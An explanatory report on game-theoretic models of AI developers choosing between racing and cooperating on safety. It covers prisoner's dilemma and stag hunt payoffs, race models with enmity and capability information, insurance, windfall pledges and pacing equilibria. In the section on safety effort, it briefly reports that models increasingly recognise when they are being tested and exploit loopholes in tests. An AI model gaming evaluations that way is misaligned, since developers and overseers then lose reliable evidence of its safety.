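# When AI Developers Gain More from Cooperating on Safety than from Racing

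## The choice between racing and cooperating

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Each developer has limited researchers, computing power ("compute") and time, and devotes most of these resources to making its next model more capable. Its safety effort is the part it devotes to lowering the chance of serious harm. A developer is racing when it builds as fast as it can and gives safety only the resources that don't slow it down.

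Whether a developer gains from racing depends on what its rivals do. This makes the choice a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies came out in favour of slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Researchers had by then worked on the problem for at least a decade.

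### What safety effort consists of

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for handling severe risks, gives a fair picture of safety work. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. If it comes close, they build safeguards, including further training, monitoring of use, identity checks and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can strip the safeguards out. If the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, staff also use alignment training, which is meant to make it pursue the goals its developer intends. The company releases the model only after a governance body has judged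 the remaining risk acceptable.

Much of this has to happen in sequence, because developers can't test a finished model before it exists, and they have to revise and retest any safeguard that fails. This delays release, and the delay may be growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it.

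Besides delaying a release, safety work can reduce performance (a self-driving car with a speed limit) and revenue (a facial recognition system that a company declines to build), according to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Together, the lost time, money and performance are the safety tax. Customers notice some of these losses. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the release of a new model, while Anthropic announced that its own new models' safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The drop could come from more accurate filters as well as from looser ones, but Anthropic thought it worth announcing either way.

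*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that building advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Askell and colleagues need only a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Safety and speed conflict as long as safety work contributes less to speed than the same staff and compute would contribute elsewhere. Safety work can still contribute something to speed, since a model that does what its users want is also a better product.

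### Why a catastrophe would hurt rivals too

In a prospectus filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would damage Anthropic's business (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This is a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that harms every developer, whichever of them caused it. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. But the mechanism is plausible, and a bad enough disaster would harm rivals physically as well as commercially. Fudenberg and Koh model the extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

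A shared hazard gives each developer a selfish reason to be careful. Whether the reason is strong enough is a matter of arithmetic.

### An example with two developers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would destroy the prize for both. Each decides once whether to race or be careful, without seeing the other's choice.

- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and disaster has a 30% chance. Each expects 0.5 × 0.70 × 100 = 35.
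- If both are careful, the chance of winning is still even, but disaster has only a 5% chance. Each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5.
- If one races alone, it wins with probability 0.8, and disaster has a 25% chance. The racer expects 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60 and the careful developer 0.2 × 0.75 × 100 = 15.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 47.5 each | A 15, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 15 | 35 each |

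If B is careful, A gets 60 by racing and 47.5 by being careful. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 15 by being careful. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and expect 35 each, although both would prefer the 47.5 they would each get if both were careful.

Joint racing is an equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint care is not an equilibrium, since either developer could gain 12.5 by racing instead. A game with this order of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

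Both developers take the danger into account. If one races while the other stays careful, the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 25%. The added risk lowers the racing developer's own expected payoff by 16, but its better odds of winning raise that payoff by 28.5, so it races. The table doesn't include the harm to everyone outside the two companies.

A low risk of disaster is a public good, which means that it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. If A is careful while B races, A's care lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. B gets the full benefit of that reduction and also takes most of A's chance at the prize. B is free-riding, or benefiting from a public good without helping to provide it. Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" and warns that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide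 similar protection. The same document allows Google, when deciding whether a release is acceptable, to consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already on the market, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but it means that one developer's low standard can lower another's.

### When the game is something else

Modest changes to the payoffs can turn the dilemma into a different game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. With these payoffs alone, the game is what game theorists call a deadlock, because both players prefer joint racing to joint safety. It becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players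 expect 59 each, and two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, so joint safety is better for both once the risk exceeds about 13%. The example of A and B also depends on the risk of disaster, since without it each developer would expect 50 whether both raced or both took care. Two developers who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

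Now suppose that speed matters less, so that a lone racer wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. Racing alone then brings 45, and being careful against a racer brings 30. If B is careful, A does best to be careful (47.5 against 45). If B races, A does best to race (35 against 30). This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. It is named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A stag hunt has two equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one, but doubt about whether the other will cooperate can keep them from reaching it. With these payoffs, A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two thirds.

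In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will be careful, so no amount of confidence in B makes cooperating the better choice. Much therefore depends on which game describes AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), presents the prisoner's dilemma as the view of those who favour racing and then disputes it on three grounds: racing brings risks of its own, its upside may be smaller than its advocates suppose, and it makes the opponent more likely to race. The last objection is the most fundamental, because the table treats B's choice as fixed while A decides. If A's racing causes B to race, A can't expect the 60 it would get by racing alone, and should instead compare the 35 it gets when both race with the 47.5 it gets when both are careful.

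Repetition has a similar effect. Askell and colleagues point out that developers in a real race interact many times, so they can reward care and retaliate against racing. They add that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, but caution that if AI advances very fast, the race may be closer to a single round.

### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, begin by explaining why most industries do not race to the bottom on safety. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators impose fines or bans. A developer with no competitors would invest in safety as far as these pressures made it profitable.

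In the example, suppose customers valued a careful developer's product at 127 instead of 100. Two careful developers would then each earn slightly more than the 60 that either could get by being the only one to race, and the dilemma would become a stag hunt. A fine of between 12.5 and 20 for racing would have the same effect. A fine above 20 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

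Askell and colleagues expect all these pressures to be weak for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may misjudge it. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Liability is weakest where the stakes are highest, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic's prospectus supports this point. The company warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In 2019, little regulation dealt with AI specifically. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found, a few jurisdictions had begun to make safety practices legal requirements, though most risk management remained voluntary.

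Competition then weakens the remaining incentive to invest in safety. When one developer cuts its safety effort to go faster, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. This can continue until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also value speed but avoid this spiral. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation and liability already make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

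People inside the industry describe the pressure in similar terms. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept developing a technology they believed could cause human extinction. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures. These statements are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they do not measure how much safety effort it displaces.

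Askell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but in many markets latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less and the conflict diminishes. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as caring only about profit, which they intend as a worst case and do not believe.

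### Five factors that favour cooperation

Cooperating, in this argument, does not mean ceasing to compete. It means keeping safety effort at an acceptable level in the expectation that others will do the same. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. Let *a* be A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when A cooperates alone, *c* when A defects alone (that is, races while B is careful) and *d* when both defect. A should cooperate if

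*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Each of the five factors changes one of these quantities. The table's examples come from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the summary OpenAI published with the paper.

| Factor | Change needed | Value in the example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | not fixed | Developers disclose what they spend on safety |
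| Shared upside | *a* rises | 47.5 | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Limited exposure | *b* rises | 15 | The EU bars electronics with lead solder, so a maker that breaks the rule takes little from the others |
| Limited advantage from defecting | *c* falls | 60 | A maker that departs from the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits few devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | 35 | One company's failure damages public trust in the whole industry |

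The factors do not work equally well alone. Trust makes no difference in the original example, where racing wins at every value of *p*, but becomes decisive once other changes have produced a stag hunt. Shared downside can even make trust counterproductive. If joint racing brought disaster with a probability above 70%, and nothing else changed, A would do better to be careful if B raced, but would still prefer to race if B were careful. Askell and colleagues note that in a game of this kind, the surer A is that B will be careful, the more tempting it is for A to race.

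A single circumstance can affect several factors at once. When the most advanced developer is only slightly ahead of the next in capability, the reward for defecting is higher, which gives each side less reason to trust the other. Real developers also choose among many levels of safety effort, can fall short unintentionally, and may disagree about whether a rival has kept its word. Askell and colleagues concede that their two-way choice omits these complications, and they don't assign numbers to the five factors. The later sections test those factors, beginning with formal models in which each developer sets its safety effort once.

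## Models in which each developer sets its safety effort once

In the simplest formal models of AI competition, each developer sets its safety effort once and can't change it after seeing what its rivals do. Safety helps a developer compete in some of these models and puts it at a disadvantage in others, depending mainly on who bears the harm from an accident and how much a small lead in speed is worth.

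### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) starts with one developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. Only the businesses bear the cost of accidents, so the developer invests in safety only because a safer model earns higher fees. For example, a travel agency that answers its customers with an AI chatbot would suffer if the chatbot gave bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

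The developer first decides how much data to collect for safety training and then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add its own safety training, which benefits nobody else. Finally, the businesses compete for consumers. Accidents cost a business *b*/*N*^β per unit it sells, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly the cost falls as *N* increases.

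Tsoy finds that the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its competitors. The business gains those customers, but for the industry they are only a transfer. By Tsoy's formulas, when two businesses sell moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in costs is worth 1.33 times as much to the business that achieves it as to the industry, and this rises to 2.33 times with five businesses.

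The developer's incentive is weaker because it receives only part of the gain in fees, even though its safety training improves the product for every business. Suppose it sells subscriptions, bargaining gives it half of the gain, and quadrupling its data only doubles the benefit. As long as the businesses also do some safety training, the developer then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate their fees separately, so they don't end up paying for it.

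More competition among the businesses can also reduce total safety investment, because it shrinks the profits that fund it. So the model supports the modest claim that a developer can profit from safety even when nobody holds it liable, because its customers have reputations to protect. The model has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when developers race each other. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and considers only fairly common failures, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data.

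### Why the market may miss rare catastrophes

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a reason to expect different incentives for the two kinds of harm. Market forces add to the pressure of liability when the risks are small or the victims are a company's customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but they give companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

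Part of Trout's explanation is that a company can't pay more than it has, which is the limit on liability described in the previous section. A developer worth $100 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $2 billion to remove the risk. Trout adds that companies may count on a government rescue, that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident, and that a disaster would damage every developer's reputation, so the one responsible would bear only part of that loss.

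Customers like the travel agency can't correct this. The agency can count its chatbot's bad answers, but it has no comparable record for estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

Trout's remedy is to require developers to insure specifically against catastrophes. An insurer can charge careless developers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. But insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. This is called moral hazard, and the requirement reduces harm only if the insurer's demands outweigh it. Trout thinks they could if one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, took on the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, but doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action.

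### A race that the less careful developer can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) leaves out customers and courts. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Scoring developers by capability plus risk-taking, where risk-taking is 1 − *s*, would give the same ranking. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

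A developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the developer's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ.

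- If the follower undercuts, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.

The follower does better by undercutting when *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

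With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only with safety below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Its expected payoff from losing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety far enough to win. If enmity is 0.25 instead, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. The follower would then need safety below 0.6 to win, but its expected payoff from losing is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it again has nothing to gain.

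The follower's safety level, chosen at the same time, limits how high the leader can set its own without losing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, calculate that the follower's safety in this equilibrium is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. In the example with enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety is 0.2. If the leader raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.41, its score would drop below the follower's and it would lose.

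Both developers would be better off if both chose full safety, since the leader would expect a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But against a fully safe leader, the follower could win with safety just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The outcome that both prefer is therefore not an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section.

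Enmity depends partly on how the winner divides the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that whoever wins will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the pledge covers half the profits, and a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to each developer. By the paper's formula, the pledge multiplies enmity by 0.625, which lowers it from the original 0.5 to about 0.31. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

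The pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.51, even though the leader gives away half of anything it wins, and raises the follower's from 0.2 to 0.35. The pledge could be hard to enforce, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. Bova and colleagues recognise this, but argue that developers gain enough from the pledge to have a strong reason to look for ways to make it credible.

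The model also assumes that each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Better safety methods, or methods that rivals share, would reduce that loss. The finding that a larger lead means more safety doesn't hold in every race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most extreme hostility by assuming that nobody prefers a disaster to a rival's victory.

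### More rivals and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a developer gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for everyone to abandon safety. They solve the model for three states of knowledge. With *e* = 1 and μ = 4, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

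| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More developers make the race more dangerous in all three rows. When everyone's capability is known, adding developers shrinks the best developer's average lead over the next, from 1.33 with two developers to 0.67 with five, and a smaller lead means less safety. When developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a developer with more rivals is less likely to win. Its own lack of safety matters only if it wins, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

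Adding developers can instead reduce the chance of disaster when each developer knows only its own capability. Weak developers then take the most risk, and the most capable developer is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. If μ is high enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two developers to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

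The table also shows, more strangely, that risk rises as developers learn more. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a reckless winner requires every developer to be weak if each knows only its own capability, but requires only that the top two be close if they know everyone's. The second condition is much more likely than the first when μ is large. When enmity and μ are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can reduce the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, two developers face a 42% chance of disaster if they know each other's capability and 56% if each knows only its own.

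In the model, developers are always safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, but they can't choose to unlearn what they know. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. The remaining choice is whether rivals should know about each other's capabilities, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins.

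Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the highest score always wins with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds. They write about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but they use the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues. A developer that is ahead by a margin *g*, after subtracting safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a margin of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the original rule.

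The difference is largest for two equally capable developers, who would both choose no safety at all in the original race. In the smoother race, a developer that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* loses *d*/2, because it wins half the time, but raises its chance of winning by *md*/4. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The loss and the gain are equal at *s* = 2/(*em*), so both developers choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. With *e* = 0.5, they choose a safety level of 0.2 when *m* is 20, 0.67 when *m* is 6, and full safety when *m* is 4 or less.

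This changes how knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects risk. Developers compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, each is tempted to cut corners to get ahead. That temptation is strong only if cutting corners is likely to secure the win. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless leads are highly decisive, meaning that whoever is ahead is very likely to win. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9, the safer option switches at *m* = 6.

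Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They treat this as a case of private information and a large perceived gap, and the space race, which followed the public launch of Sputnik, as a case of public information and a small gap. Both cases involve the same two countries and begin in October 1957, so the comparison depends heavily on how one classifies them. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible but provide little test of it.

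In some races the loser's technology is dangerous too, for instance because both sides run risky tests along the way. Each side's caution then slows it just as much, but its rival's recklessness can still ruin it. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its capability, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues puts each side's safety 45% lower than in a race where only the winner's safety matters, unless that race was mild enough for full safety. Frontier AI seems closer to the version in which both sides' safety matters, since a developer in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

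### Is fear of disaster enough?

A natural objection to all of this is that a developer that fears a disaster more than a rival's victory has a reason not to cut corners. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) makes the objection exact. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its safety) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

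When both developers are equally safe, the right-hand side is *e*. Suppose that each has a safety level of 0.8 and a 50% chance of winning, and that one of them can raise its chance to 60% by lowering its safety to 0.72. This reduces its safety by a tenth and increases its chance of winning by a fifth. If *e* is 0.25, its expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.67, so it does better to keep its safety at 0.8. If *e* is 0.9, its expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.46, so it does better to lower its safety.

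A developer's incentive to race also depends on how safe its rival is. If a developer has safety of 0.6 and enmity of 0.25, a win by a rival with safety of 0.9 is worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to it, while its own win is worth only 0.6. The developer should therefore prefer that the rival win, and it has no reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

On this account, *Racing to the Precipice* reaches such bleak results because its payoffs jump suddenly. An arbitrarily small cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, and a developer will accept almost any small increase in risk for that, so fear of disaster doesn't stop developers in that model from cutting safety. With *e* = 0.25, a disaster is four times as bad for a developer as a rival's safe win, yet a leader with a lead of 0.1 still chooses a safety level of only 0.4.

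The objection holds for races with uncertain winners. It is weaker where a small lead decides the race, and weaker still where developers are confident that their own AI will be safe, because they then see little danger to weigh against winning.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) adds the option of not building the AI at all, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one side builds, it gains *W* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* in a disaster with probability *q*. Building alone is worse than a joint pause whenever *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

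Above the threshold, the game is the stag hunt described in the previous section, and each side needs assurance that the other will stop before it stops itself. The result also depends on how much a decision-maker values winning. One reader of the essay replied that a person who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may see a pause as a threat to their own life, which raises *W* and so the risk they will accept.

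### Racing at an expected loss

Developers may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, together they put a larger share into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

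They also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a university account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example of this, five developers race for a prize worth 100, with a 40% chance of a disaster in which each loses 200. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A developer that drops out while the other four continue still faces the risk of disaster, and expects −80 if its departure leaves that risk unchanged. If it stays, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects −68. Staying is better by 12, although all five would get 0 if none of them raced.

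This would explain why a company's leaders might, without hypocrisy, warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to build it. A common rule would spare companies a race that none of them can profitably leave on its own. But leaders who exaggerate the danger or want rules that burden their competitors would likely behave the same way, so this behaviour doesn't confirm the model.

The effect of resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but safer when it is below, because firms can then do more safety work alongside their work on speed. Limiting every developer's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few developers. The theory alone doesn't show whether today's industry is below the critical number.

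Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit by credibly committing itself to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down, which makes the race safer for everyone. How far this holds depends on the kind of race. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the follower commits to safety of 0.6, the leader can raise its own safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and still win, which doubles both payoffs. But if the leader commits to 0.6, the follower wins with safety just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster stays at about 60%. The leader must commit to more than 0.6 to reduce that risk. If it commits to full safety, the follower wins with safety just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. However, the leader loses the race and still expects a payoff of no more than 0.4, so it has no selfish reason to make such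 a commitment.

### What changes when the choice is not made once

A commitment works only if rivals see it before they choose, so it departs from the assumption that everyone chooses at the same moment. Armstrong and colleagues also depart from this assumption when they explain how developers might reach the model's equilibrium, imagining that each developer gradually cuts its safety as the others do the same. But developers that can see and respond to each other's cuts can also see and respond to restraint, which allows strategies that a single choice rules out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any such process for simplicity.

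The single prize at the end is another simplification. A reader of the 2018 essay suggested modelling AI development as hundreds of rounds, with each developer receiving money and power in every round in proportion to its investment in capability. A developer that falls behind in one round then has less to spend in the next. The pressure to neglect safety would come from the rewards of a slightly better product, even if nobody expected a final winner.

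Timing can also favour caution, or at least delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy a risky AI system. An advantage to being first can make them deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experience, and if all the firms do this, they deploy less than would maximise their joint profits. Models with one simultaneous choice leave out this kind of waiting, because no firm can observe its rivals before it chooses.

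The assumption fits best where rivals can't observe a decision in time to respond. For example, a developer might shorten its testing in the last weeks before a release, and its competitors might find out months later or never. The assumption fits less well for a public delay or a published safety standard, which rivals can see and match. In those cases, the outcome also depends on how quickly developers can notice and respond to each other's decisions.

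## Models in which developers can slow down and watch each other

Two developers that can watch each other can slow down or speed up together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study when two developers would choose pacing (slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up) without a government forcing them to. The developers in their model care only about profit, see each other's capabilities immediately and can change speed at any moment.

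### Two developers and a safety threshold

Each developer picks a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing). One unit of capability is what a developer gains in a year of racing. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. It rises by *g* units a year whatever the developers do, with *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. While that developer is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits has hazard λ, which is the yearly rate at which it occurs if it hasn't occurred yet. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because models above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

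Each unit of a developer's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, profits grow by α − β a year if both race. The developers discount future profits at *r* a year, which must be more than α − β.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the developers all start exactly at the threshold.

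- If both pace, they move along the threshold at speed *g*. Their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year without risk, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth *P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).
- If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year but may end at any time. The hazard lowers their value just as a higher discount rate would, so each dollar is worth *R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

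λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the developers give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.10 a year and *g* is 0.6, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 6% under pacing. Pacing is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of at least 4% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 11.1 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years if the hazard is 2%, but 9.1 if it is 6%.

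A hazard just below 4% a year counts as low in this model, but over ten years it adds up to nearly a one-in-three chance of disaster. These developers would accept that risk for four extra percentage points of growth. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm to society.

### Why racing and pacing can both be equilibria

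The 4% cutoff compares slowing together with racing together. A developer whose rival will race no matter what has to compare slowing alone with racing. Suppose α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, and the developer is at the threshold with enough of a lead to last a year. If it slows to the speed of safety progress for that year, it ends up with 0.4 units less capability than if it had raced, which lowers its later profits by about 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. If its rival had slowed too, the rival's lower capability would have given back 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%, for a net loss of 4%. The developer avoids a year of hazard in both cases, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% a year here.

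The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- **Below 4%, only racing.** Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because a developer that races is sure of at least *R*, which is now more than *P*. A slow rival would only add to its profits.
- **From 4% to 10%, racing or pacing.** Each is an equilibrium if both developers expect it.
- **Above 10%, only pacing.** Racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did.

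These results assume that strategies depend only on the developers' current positions. If strategies can also depend on past behaviour, permanent pacing is still impossible in the low region, but Fudenberg and Koh's proof that racing is the only outcome there requires developers to discount the future heavily. With the example's profit figures, *r* + λ would have to exceed 85% a year.

In the middle region both developers prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, as in the stag hunt described earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and its payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced. If both developers expect pacing, neither gains by speeding up, because its rival would immediately do the same. The developer that sped up would never build a lead, so it would get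 the value of joint racing, which is lower than the value of pacing.

The pacing strategy requires more restraint from the leader, which must keep to the threshold and let its lead disappear while the developer behind races to catch up. The strategy can fail if the developers start too late. If they are level but already above the threshold, pausing means forgoing growth while the hazard continues. By the paper's formulas, with a hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 15%, they would pause if safety would take up to 1.8 years to catch up, and both would keep racing if it would take longer.

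The outcome developers prefer isn't always safe, either. In part of the middle region, including the example with a 6% hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that leaves both developers better off than pacing does. The developers take turns developing past the threshold, each accepting some danger now in return for its own turn later.

### Faster safety progress and patience

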